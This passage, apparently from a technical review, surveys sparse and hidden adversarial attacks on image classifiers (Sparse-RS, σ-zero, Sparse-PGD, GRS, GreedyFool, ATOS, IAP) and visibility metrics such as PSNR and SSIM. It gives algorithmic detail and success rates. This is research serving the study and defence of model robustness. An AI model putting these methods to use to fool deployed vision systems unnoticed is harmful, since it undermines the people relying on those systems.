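| JSMA | 100% | 3.91% | 8.73 |
| One-pixel attack, extended | 100% | 0.2% | 167.4 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 1.27% | 0.69 |

These shares correspond to about 40, 2 and 13 pixels. The evolutionary search found the sparsest changes but took over 200 times as long as SparseFool, which made it too slow for ImageNet. On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled four networks on every image by changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. Setting a similar number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255 fooled the same networks only 10% to 18% of the time, so the choice of pixels matters.

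### Random search with a memory

Sparse-RS, a random search by Croce and colleagues, starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. In each step, it swaps some of them for new random pixels, also in random extreme colours, and runs the classifier. It keeps the swap if the loss improves and otherwise undoes it. With k = 20, it may swap 16 pixels per step at first and only one or two near the end.

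*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses a simplified model to show why keeping only improvements works well. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and a 20-pixel attack succeeds once it includes 10 of them. An attacker who chose pixels at random and accepted every new set would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries. An attacker who swapped one random pixel at a time and kept only the improvements would need about 300 tries on average, because each helpful pixel stays in the set once found.

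Sparse-RS chooses pixels without using the gradient, so it works even when the gradient is useless or misleading, but it wastes many queries when the gradient is informative.

### A smooth version of the count

The number of changed coordinates has no useful gradient. It stays the same while a change shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001, then drops by one when the change reaches zero. In σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation:

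δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

With σ set to 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack can then use the gradient to reduce the count.

The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of coordinates, plus a classification loss that is at least 1 while the answer is correct and 0 once it is wrong. The search therefore concentrates on fooling the classifier until it succeeds and then on removing changes. One iteration goes as follows:

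1. Compute the gradient of the combined objective and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold, initially 0.3, to zero.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the classifier is now wrong, and lower it slightly if it is still right.

The program keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changes. The threshold is needed to remove the many tiny changes that the smooth count leaves in place. On one CIFAR-10 model, removing the threshold raised the median number of changed coordinates from 32 to 3,070 out of 3,072.

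Cinà and colleagues count an attack as successful, with no changes needed, if the model already misclassifies the image. Among the remaining images, σ-zero fooled a standard CIFAR-10 model 99% of the time and one trained to resist attacks 74% of the time by changing at most 24 coordinates per image. On ImageNet, changing at most 50 of an image's 150,528 coordinates gave a standard ResNet-18 a robust error of 95.9%.

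### Separate searches for position and colour

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2025) stores the positions of the changed pixels separately from their colour changes. As in the method of Fan and colleagues, the perturbation is a product, δ = p · m, where p contains the colour changes and the mask m marks the k selected pixels. Gradient steps can't adjust a mask whose values are only 0 or 1, so each pixel also has a continuous score, and the k pixels with the highest scores make up the mask.

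Suppose k is 2 and four pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, so the mask selects the first two. In each iteration, Sparse-PGD runs the classifier on the altered image and computes the gradient. It moves the colours by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in ordinary PGD, and the scores by a step of total length 0.25. If the score step is (−0.1, −0.05, 0.2, 0.1), the new scores are 0.8, 0.55, 0.7 and −0.1, and the third pixel replaces the second in the mask. If the mask stays the same for three iterations without success, the program draws new random scores to avoid getting stuck.

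The projected version of the attack updates only the colours of the selected pixels, which is good for refining the current set. The unprojected version also updates the colours of the other pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when the mask first selects it.

These details make a large difference. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that a standard ResNet-50 classified 48.2% of ImageNet images correctly after a 50-pixel attack with Croce and Hein's simpler sparse version of PGD, but only 3.7% after one with projected Sparse-PGD.

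Zhong and Liu combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets up to 10,000 iterations, and the ensemble succeeds if any of them does. With 15 pixels, it fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network on every test image. The same framework can attack regions if each score stands for a row or patch instead of a pixel. Changing two 3 × 3 patches, at most 18 pixels, reduced a standard network's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.7%.

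The ensemble needs all three attacks because each does badly on some models. On one CIFAR-10 model that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD, 75% of images survived either version of Sparse-PGD with 20 pixels, but 35% survived Sparse-RS. On XCiT-S12, an ImageNet model trained to resist attacks, 40.3% survived Sparse-RS with 50 pixels and 30.5% survived projected Sparse-PGD.

### Letting the gradient suggest and the loss decide

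*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced gradient-guided random search (GRS) in November 2026, which combines the two approaches. Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if it helps, but it uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try. The attack succeeds when the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, falls below zero.

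For each unchanged pixel, GRS estimates how much the best new colour would lower the margin. Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and the margin's gradient there is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and reducing green and blue to 0 should lower it by another 0.07 and 0.10. The pixel's score for being added to the set is therefore 0.41, and its new colour would be pure red. For each pixel already in the set, GRS uses the same gradient to estimate how much that pixel is contributing.

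GRS then draws pixels to add and drop at random, favouring high scores for adding and low contributions for dropping. The probability of drawing a pixel is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations its score is above average (for adding) or its contribution is below average (for dropping). A lower temperature T makes the draw follow the ranking more closely. GRS uses T = 4 for adding, so a pixel with z = 4 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses T = 1 for dropping, so a pixel with z = 4 is about 55 times as likely to be drawn.

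After making the swap, GRS runs the classifier and accepts the new image only if its margin is lower. Until it accepts a swap, it normally avoids proposing the same pixel again. Otherwise, it would keep returning to the same few high-scoring pixels, because the gradient doesn't change until the image does.

### When does the gradient rank pixels reliably?

To choose these settings, the researchers stopped the search partway on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. They tried adding each unchanged pixel to the perturbation and removing each changed one, then compared the results with the gradient's predicted rankings. The table gives the rank correlations shortly before step 1,000, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

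| Models | Which pixels to add | Which pixels to drop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained to resist L2 or L-infinity attacks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against Sparse-PGD | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, standard | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four trained to resist L-infinity attacks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

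The gradient is a weak guide to which pixels to add, even on models where it helps. On ImageNet, it is much better at identifying which of the already changed pixels contribute least. On the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, it is worse than random at both tasks, which explains why Sparse-PGD does so badly against them.

Curvature makes the gradient less reliable for large changes, and it can matter most at the pixels with the largest gradients. On two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, the gradient predicted that adding any of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

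This is why GRS follows the ranking loosely when it adds pixels. In preliminary tests on two ImageNet models, adding pixels with T = 1 left 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% for T = 4. With T at 2 or lower, the attack would in effect choose among one to three of about 50,000 pixels.

The sign of the gradient is more useful for choosing a colour. Each pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess picks the best one 12.5% of the time. The colour given by the gradient's sign was the best one 26% to 36% of the time on the nine resistant CIFAR-10 models and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet. On the models trained against Sparse-PGD, it was no better than chance.

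The reliability of the ranking for dropping pixels also predicts which older attack works better. Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on the five CIFAR-10 models where the correlation was at least 0.36, and Sparse-RS won on the seven where it was at most 0.25. The first five are the four models trained against L2 attacks and a vision transformer trained against L-infinity attacks.

Checking each swap against the real loss mattered more than any of these refinements. When GRS accepted every swap, the share of images still correctly classified rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

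### One attack compared with three

The main comparison covered 13 settings on CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models with k = 50. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight of these 18 settings, significantly weaker in one and not significantly different in nine. The table shows a selection. The middle columns give robust accuracy, the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The last two give approximate attack success rates, calculated from robust accuracy and each model's usual accuracy.

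| Dataset and model | k (pixels) | Robust accuracy, ensemble | Robust accuracy, GRS | Success, ensemble | Success, GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard PreAct ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks | 20 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 93% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 95% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 32% | 35% |
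| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 97% | 96% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks | 50 | 7.6% | 6.7% | 86% | 88% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 trained against L-infinity attacks | 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 61% | 64% |

Changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 photograph, fools a standard ImageNet model almost every time. With 20 pixels, GRS reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 17.2%, a success rate of about 78%. On CIFAR-10, an earlier version of GRS fooled the standard model on roughly three-quarters of images by changing only three pixels. The last CIFAR-10 row shows that training against sparse attacks can make them much less effective (see "How do file formats, defences and detectors affect the comparison?").

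GRS also takes less compute than the ensemble. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS are equivalent to 30,000 forward passes, while the ensemble can take up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three members of the ensemble run in full.

Neither GRS nor the ensemble finds every successful perturbation. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS fooled the model on 455 images where the ensemble failed, and the ensemble fooled it on 263 where GRS failed. On XCiT-S12, using both reduced robust accuracy to 23.4%, three points lower than with GRS alone. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that an image is safe, and all these success rates are lower bounds. GRS also needs gradients, so an attacker who can only submit images and see the scores needs a method like Sparse-RS.

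It is still unclear why GRS did as well as Sparse-RS on one of the two models trained against Sparse-PGD and left 3.4 percentage points fewer images correctly classified on the other. On both models, the gradient's rankings were misleading and its suggested colours were no better than chance.

### Counting pixels or coordinates

The one-pixel attack, Sparse-PGD and GRS count pixels, while σ-zero counts coordinates. This difference can reverse the attacks' ranking. Cinà and colleagues reported that σ-zero beat Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the tests with GRS, σ-zero did much worse. At k = 20, the nine resistant CIFAR-10 models still classified 19% to 37% of images correctly under σ-zero, compared with 3% to 12% under GRS. The table gives both groups' results for XCiT-S12 on ImageNet as robust error.

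| Attack | 100 coordinates | 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.8% | 62.8% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 45.9% | 59.7% |

σ-zero did worse under the second limit, even though fifty pixels contain 150 coordinates, more than the first limit allows. This is probably because σ-zero is designed to minimise the number of coordinates it changes, regardless of how many pixels they are in. It may change 80 coordinates in 80 different pixels, which is within the first limit but not the second. The other attacks can change all three channels of a pixel and still have it count as one. The number of iterations also differed between the columns. In the first, σ-zero and Sparse-PGD had 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS had 2,000, while all three had 10,000 in the second.

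### Why the changed pixels usually have extreme colours

An L0 limit doesn't restrict the size of each change. If the loss were linear, the best value for each channel would always be 0 or 1, as in the GRS example, where the best colour was pure red. Using only these values also makes the search much easier, since each pixel then has eight possible colours instead of 16.8 million. Sparse-RS and GRS therefore use only 0 and 1. Sparse-PGD allows values in between, but repeated steps of 0.25 in the same direction soon reach 0 or 1.

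Extreme colours are easy to see, but researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Su and colleagues hoped changing as few pixels as possible would help hide an attack, and pointed out that JSMA's changes to about 4% of the pixels can be obvious. Cinà and colleagues reply that sparse perturbations are clearly visible and that invisibility is not their aim, and they call the opposite view a common misconception. They want to find out whether, and how far, changing a few input values can fool a model.

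Extreme values aren't always necessary, however. Modas and colleagues limited how far SparseFool could change each value in 100 ImageNet images and used it to attack the network ResNet-101. The attack succeeded on every image at every limit they tried, and raising the limit above about 25 on the 0–255 scale hardly reduced the number of pixels it needed. But SparseFool typically changes more than 100 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, so each pixel needs to contribute less than in an attack that changes only 20.

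## Can changes to a few pixels or one region be hidden?

An attacker can hide a sparse perturbation, but usually has to change many more pixels to do so. In 2019, Croce and Hein illustrated this with three attacks on one photograph. The first changed 0.04% of the pixels, about 20 out of 50,176, and the dots are plainly visible. The second capped every change at the same small amount and changed 2.7% of the pixels, about 1,350, but the changes are still visible. The third also changed 2.7%, but allowed larger changes where the picture already varied, and the changes are hard to find even in an enlarged view.

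### A map that avoids flat areas and straight edges

The third attack takes its limits from a visibility map that Croce and Hein call the σ-map. For each colour channel of each pixel, they compute two standard deviations (SDs). One covers the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and the other covers the pixel and the neighbours above and below it. With image values between 0 and 1, σ is the square root of the smaller SD. The attacker may then change the original value x to

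y = (1 + λσ) · x

where λ can be anything between −κ and κ.

Using the smaller SD limits changes along horizontal and vertical edges. Where the side of a building meets the sky, for example, brightness jumps from left to right but hardly varies from top to bottom, so σ is close to zero. Croce and Hein found that changes along such edges are easy to see even if the new colour resembles that of a neighbouring pixel.

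The table applies the formula to the centres of the three blocks from "How are whole-image changes matched to what the eye misses?", treating each as one colour channel. It uses κ = 0.4, Croce and Hein's setting for CIFAR-10, and gives standard deviations and changes in steps of 1/255.

| Block | Left-right SD | Up-down SD | σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.043 | 3.4 |
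| Textured | 24.9 | 29.4 | 0.31 | 12.5 |
| Edge | 70.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Luo and colleagues' map, the edge was the best of the three places to hide a change, but the σ-map allows no change there. The σ-map allows larger changes in the nearly flat block, because taking a square root enlarges small values. Without the square root, the limits would be 0.15 steps for the flat block and 3.9 for the textured one. Croce and Hein wanted to give the attacker more freedom while still ruling out changes to areas with no variation. A diagonal edge varies both horizontally and vertically, so the σ-map allows changes there.

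The formula also limits colour shifts. The attacker chooses a single λ for all three channels of a pixel, so the channels brighten or darken together. If σ is the same in all three, the pixel's saturation doesn't change.

### Searching with and without the map

Croce and Hein built two attacks that can work with or without the map. CornerSearch, which needs only the class scores, starts by changing one pixel at a time. Without the map, it tries eight extreme colours for each pixel, or about 400,000 altered copies of an ImageNet photograph. With the map, it tries only the largest permitted increase and decrease in each pixel's brightness. It then ranks these changes by how much each raises another class's score relative to the correct class's.

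If no single change fools the classifier, CornerSearch combines k changes drawn at random from the top N. The probability of drawing the change ranked i-th is (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so with N = 100 the first is 199 times as likely as the last. After trying 1,000 combinations for each class, it raises k by one. Without the map, CornerSearch fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 99.6% of images by changing a median of two pixels. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, it succeeded on 93.3% with a median of 50 pixels but took about 16 minutes per image.

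The second attack, PGD₀, takes ordinary gradient steps but keeps the changes to only k pixels. It ranks pixels by how much the capped change reduces the squared error from the proposed change, compared with leaving the pixel unchanged. It doesn't rank them by the size of the proposed change because the cap may remove most of a large change. Suppose the gradient step proposes a change of 0.5 to a greyscale pixel with a cap of 0.1. The squared error is 0.25 with no change and 0.16 with the capped change, so the gain is 0.09. For a second pixel with a proposed change of 0.35 and a cap of 0.3, the squared error falls from 0.1225 to 0.0025, a gain of 0.12. PGD₀ therefore ranks the second pixel higher. σ-PGD is the version that takes its caps from the σ-map.

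Both attacks succeeded much less often with the map, which made the changes smaller, even though they could change ten times as many pixels. With ten pixels and no visibility limit, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 88.4% accuracy classified only 2.2% of images correctly after CornerSearch and 7.0% after PGD₀. With the map and 100 pixels, it classified 52.4% correctly after CornerSearch and 27.6% after σ-PGD, which correspond to attack success rates of roughly 41% and 69%.

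σ-PGD succeeded more often than CornerSearch, but its changes were easier to see because it always uses all k pixels and sometimes changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. CornerSearch usually needs only a few of the permitted pixels. Reducing κ to 0.25 made σ-PGD's changes less visible but also made it fail more often.

### A learned map and a two-stage search

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, objected that the σ-map depends only on a pixel's immediate surroundings and not on what the picture shows. They instead trained a neural network, the generator, to give each pixel a distortion value between 0 and 1, with high values where a change would be easy to see. The program adds random noise of up to 8/255, multiplied by 1 minus this value, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish noisy images from originals. If the generator gave every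 pixel a value of 1, there would be no noise to detect, so training also penalises high values. The generator therefore learns to allow noise where the discriminator is least likely to detect it. Training used no human judgements, so the map may not match what people see.

GreedyFool's first stage selects pixels to change. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight from the map, which is 0 for the 30% of pixels with the highest distortion and 1 for the 25% with the lowest. It selects the pixels with the largest products, adjusts all the pixels selected so far and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake. The second stage undoes unnecessary changes. It restores the pixel with the smallest change, then checks whether the attack still works at any strength up to the cap. If so, the pixel stays restored. Otherwise, GreedyFool puts the change back and tries the next pixel.

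Dong and colleagues tested each part on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, whose input has 89,401 pixels, with a cap of 10/255. The median number of changed pixels was 188 with the first stage alone and 161 with both stages. Adding the map raised the median by 38%, to 222.5, but it also lowered the accuracy of a network trained to recognise attacked images from 75.4% to 67.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether people saw a difference.

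Tightening the cap had a much larger effect. GreedyFool succeeded on every image in all five settings in the table.

| Cap (steps of 1/255) | Median pixels changed | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 41 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 0.25% |
| 5 | 472 | 0.53% |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 1.25% |

Making the cap about 100 times smaller increased the number of changed pixels 42-fold. The increase is less than a hundredfold partly because few pixels have room to move by nearly 255 steps.

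A tight cap lowered the success rate of targeted attacks more. With 1,000 pixels, GreedyFool reached the chosen class on 84.9% of images without a tight cap and on 8.2% with a cap of 10/255. With 4,000 pixels and the same cap, it succeeded on only 70.6%.

Dong and colleagues also measured how many more pixels an attack needs when it uses the σ-map. In untargeted attacks, PGD₀ succeeded 92.6% of the time with 200 pixels, while σ-PGD needed 1,000 pixels to reach 91.0%.

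### Fixing the number of changes, or charging for each one

SAPF, Fan and colleagues' method, multiplies each magnitude by a selector of 0 or 1 and fixes the number of changes in advance. During the search, SAPF lets the selectors vary continuously but gradually enforces two conditions that only 0s and 1s can satisfy together. With two selectors, the first condition confines them to a square with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second to the circle that meets the square only at those corners. SAPF alternates between improving the magnitudes and the selectors.

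To hide the perturbation, Fan and colleagues give each pixel a weight that is high where local variation is low. Another version also takes brightness into account. On a photograph of a conch, equal weights put some of the largest changes in the plain background, while the version with brightness put hardly any there. The number of changes is fixed, so any harm from the weights would appear as larger changes or more failures, but Fan and colleagues report neither.

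They did vary the number of changed coordinates without the weights. As that number rose, the largest change and the L2 norm fell, while the L1 norm grew. In their main targeted tests on ImageNet, SAPF succeeded every time, but its perturbations were hardly sparse. They altered 56,218 coordinates on average, or 21% of the image, with an average change of only half an 8-bit step.

*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) penalizes each changed coordinate instead of fixing the number of changes, and caps every change at 0.05, or about 13 steps. After each gradient step, the attack calculates the same gain as PGD₀ for every coordinate and keeps the change only if the gain exceeds the penalty. The penalty starts so high that almost nothing changes, then falls in stages, each starting from the previous stage's solution.

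Each stage may add only a limited number of coordinates. If the average change is far below the cap, the attack isn't fully using the coordinates it already has, so it strengthens those changes for a while and adds new coordinates more slowly.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, this method changed 387 coordinates on average, compared with 1,128 for GreedyFool at the same cap. In targeted attacks, it changed 2,706, GreedyFool changed 10,837, and SAPF changed 54,743 with a similar maximum change. All three succeeded every time. A better search can therefore recover much of the sparsity lost to a cap, although this one took almost nine minutes per ImageNet image. Zhu and colleagues didn't report results without the cap, so the number of extra coordinates the cap required is unknown.

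### Gathering the changes into groups

An attacker can concentrate changes in a few places in an image by using group sparsity, which penalises the number of affected groups of pixels. Zhu and colleagues divided ImageNet images into 423 groups, and their targeted attack changed pixels in fewer than nine of them on average. But the number of changed coordinates rose from 2,706 to 7,711, because once an attack has changed one pixel in a group, it can change the others without further penalty.

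With fixed groups, a useful area may straddle several of them. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this with overlapping groups. Their attack, ATOS, slides a square window across the image and adds this penalty at each position:

1 − exp(−S/(2σ²))

Here S is the sum of the squared changes inside the window. The constant σ, which is unrelated to the σ-map, shrinks during the search. When σ is very small, the penalty is 0 for an unchanged window and almost 1 for a changed one, so the total approximates the number of changed windows.

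On CIFAR-10, the window is 4 × 4 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, so each pixel that isn't near the image border belongs to 16 windows. Changing two adjacent pixels affects 20 windows, compared with 32 for two pixels far apart. This encourages clustered changes without fixing the clusters' shape or position in advance.

ATOS can also treat each pixel as its own group, and it can penalize the largest change to make the perturbation fainter. The table shows how many pixels it changed in untargeted attacks, which succeeded on every image in every setting.

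| Model | Single pixels | Single pixels, faint | Groups | Groups, faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 48 | 15 | 101 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 98 | 739 | 666 | 1,342 |
| Vision transformer ViT-S/16, ImageNet | 211 | 459 | 860 | 1,249 |

Making the changes fainter multiplied the number of individually changed pixels by two to eight. On ResNet-152, grouping the changes and making them fainter increased the number of changed pixels nearly 14-fold.

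The largest change in the faint group attacks on ImageNet averaged about seven steps. Heshmati and colleagues consider almost all of these perturbations imperceptible, but they base this on the size of the changes, not on a test with people. ATOS doesn't account for texture, so it may make a seven-step change in a clear sky, where the change could be visible.

Neither ATOS nor three earlier group attacks could fool two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks without making visible changes. Against these models, the changes from ATOS tended to look like parts of objects in the new class. Heshmati and colleagues suggest using such images to show which features a model uses to recognize a class.

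### A patch that keeps the original picture

Most patch attacks replace part of the picture with something conspicuous. *IAP* instead alters the original pixels as discreetly as possible. It first looks for a square that strongly influences the model and has enough texture to hide the changes.

The attack measures influence with Grad-CAM, which shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies in an image. Grad-CAM weights each feature map from the network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class's score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. To measure how well each pixel can hide changes, the attack uses a version of the σ-map that averages over the colour channels. The score of a possible position is roughly the sum of influence times σ over all its pixels. A pixel with an influence of 0.8 and a σ of 0.1 contributes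 0.08, less than the 0.15 from a pixel with an influence of 0.5 and a σ of 0.3.

The attack then raises the probability of a chosen class while penalising visible change, which it measures with Luo and colleagues' sensitivity distance. For each pixel, it averages the gradient over the three channels and multiplies the step by σ and by each channel's current value, so all three channels change by the same percentage. For example, a pixel might go from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.66, 0.33, 0.11), which is brighter but the same basic colour. This rule is the main reason the changes are hard to see. A standard optimiser that adjusted each channel separately succeeded slightly more often but left patches that were much easier to see.

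The main ImageNet test used 1,000 photographs and a patch of 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. The attacker had to make the classifier label the photographs "toaster". The table compares the attack with PGD confined to a patch, with pixel changes capped at 16/255. The similarity scores cover only the patch, and a lower LPIPS means a closer match.

| Network | Success, IAP | Success, PGD | SSIM, IAP | SSIM, PGD | LPIPS, IAP | LPIPS, PGD |
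|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| VGG16 | 99.1% | 96.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 99.6% | 98.8% | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Swin Transformer Base | 99.4% | 70.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The attack does not cap the size of each colour change, yet its images matched the originals better than those made by PGD with a uniform cap. Restricting where and how the colours change preserved the image more effectively than the cap did. An ordinary visible patch, made with the method of Brown and colleagues, had an SSIM of 0.01 or less on all four networks.

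*IAP* also reports a test with 28 people, all with a background in machine learning. Each saw 20 pairs of original and attacked images and could answer that the left, the right, both or neither had been attacked. They correctly identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the pairs with IAP's patches, compared with 94.5% for capped PGD. This is good evidence that a patch can escape notice, since the participants knew about the attacks and had the original for comparison. However, someone with only a faint suspicion could answer "neither", so the 4.2% is not comparable with results from tests that force a choice between two images, where guessing alone gives 50%.

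Larger patches were also easier to hide, because the attack could spread its changes over more pixels. They succeeded more often, with a success rate on Swin Transformer Base of 99.4% when the patch covered 14% of the image and 72.2% when it covered 2%. The patch was harder to hide without access to the model. A black-box version using up to 12,000 queries succeeded in 89% to 97% of untargeted attacks, but its LPIPS was 0.22 to 0.27.

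### From a few pixels towards the whole image

Limiting how visible the changes are forces an attack to change more pixels. A cap on the change to each pixel reduces how much each one can contribute, so the attack needs more of them. A visibility map excludes some of the most influential pixels, so the attack has to replace them with a larger number of weaker ones. In GreedyFool, the cap had a much larger effect. Lowering it from 255 to 10 steps multiplied the number of changed pixels by eight, while the map increased the number by 38%.

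An attack with the σ-map is a weighted whole-image attack that also limits how many pixels change. This limit matters less as the attacker allows more pixels, but most hidden sparse attacks still change far less than the whole image. GreedyFool changed 1.25% of the pixels at its tightest cap, and the 1,342 pixels that ATOS changed on ResNet-152 would be 2.7% of a 224 × 224 image.

Hidden sparse attacks also resemble whole-image attacks in that similar defences work against both. Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 models against different attacks and measured the share of images each model still classified correctly.

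| Training | 10 pixels, no visibility limit (CornerSearch) | 100 pixels, σ-map (σ-PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 10.8% | 50.4% |
| Against L0 attacks | 46.0% | 34.6% |

Training against faint changes to the whole image helped much more against the hidden attack than against the visible one, while training against a few strong changes helped more against the visible attack. The pattern was similar on MNIST.

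### Dots and borders that still show

Limiting how much each pixel can change doesn't by itself hide isolated dots. Croce and Hein's capped attack limited each change to 0.05 on ImageNet, but some pixels still clashed with their neighbours and others stood out in areas of uniform colour. Methods that take texture into account can also leave dots. IAP's updates, for example, don't account for the colours of neighbouring pixels, so a single pixel can become unnaturally bright or dark.

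A changed region can also be visible because of its outline. If an attack brightens a square on a plain wall by five steps, no pixel inside the square stands out from the others, but a faint edge appears where the change stops. IAP's penalty applies to each pixel separately, so it doesn't specifically discourage such an edge, though the attack partly avoids the problem by making smaller changes where there is little texture. ATOS has no such protection, and its changes can also form a regular pattern. On ViT-S/16, which processes an image in square blocks, even the ungrouped changes tended to follow the grid of blocks.

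Grouping the changes by superpixel, as SPARC does, makes new edges less likely. Fan and colleagues tried this with 350 superpixels per image. In their examples, the changes became concentrated on the main object but also became larger.

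## What do the standard visibility measures count?

Researchers usually judge how well an attack is hidden with a formula that compares the altered image with the original. The most common formulas are peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the structural similarity index (SSIM), learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) and deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS). Each reduces thousands of local differences to one number, so a few obvious dots can score as well as faint noise over the whole picture.

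### Mean squared error and PSNR

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change over all n coordinates, and PSNR puts it on a logarithmic scale:

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)/n

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255²/MSE)

The changes here are in steps of 1/255. Doubling every change lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels (dB).

Suppose an attack changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image by 2 steps. The MSE is 4 and the PSNR is about 42.1 dB. The squared changes add up to 602,112. A single change of 128 steps has a square of 16,384, so changing about 37 values by 128 steps, or roughly 12 pixels if all three channels change, gives the same PSNR. Turning three black pixels white gives 42.2 dB.

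For images of the same size, PSNR ranks perturbations in the same order as the L2 norm, so it also doesn't measure where the changes are or how they fit together. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give blurring as a well-known example of L2 failing, because a blurred picture can look very different from the original while the L2 distance between them is small.

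### SSIM and the effect of averaging

SSIM compares small windows of the two images. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image, it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The first fraction compares the mean brightnesses, μₓ and μᵧ. The second uses the variances, σₓ² and σᵧ², and the covariance σₓᵧ to compare contrast and pattern. The constants prevent division by zero. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses the standard values, C₁ = 6.5 and C₂ = 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The program averages the result over all windows and, for colour images, over the three channels.

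Suppose 12 scattered pixels in a flat grey image are raised from 100 to 228, and the program uses 11 × 11 windows with equal pixel weights, moved one pixel at a time. In a window with one changed pixel, the mean rises only from 100 to 101, but the variance rises from 0 to 134. The second fraction is then 58.5/(134 + 58.5), so the window's SSIM is only 0.30. However, each changed pixel lies in at most 121 windows, so the 12 pixels affect at most 1,452 of the 45,796 windows, or 3.2%. The unchanged windows score 1, which brings the average up to 0.98.

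The table compares these dots with two changes to the whole image. The textured image has the same mean brightness and a standard deviation of 25.8 in each window, as in the textured block used earlier.

| Change | PSNR (dB) | SSIM, flat image | SSIM, textured image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 2 | 42.1 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| A random half of the values rise by 2, the rest fall by 2 | 42.1 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
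| 12 scattered pixels rise by 128 | 42.2 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

Unlike PSNR, SSIM distinguishes grain from an even shift in brightness. It also penalises noise less in textured areas, much as contrast masking would suggest. But on the flat image it scores the 12 bright dots better than noise of two steps.

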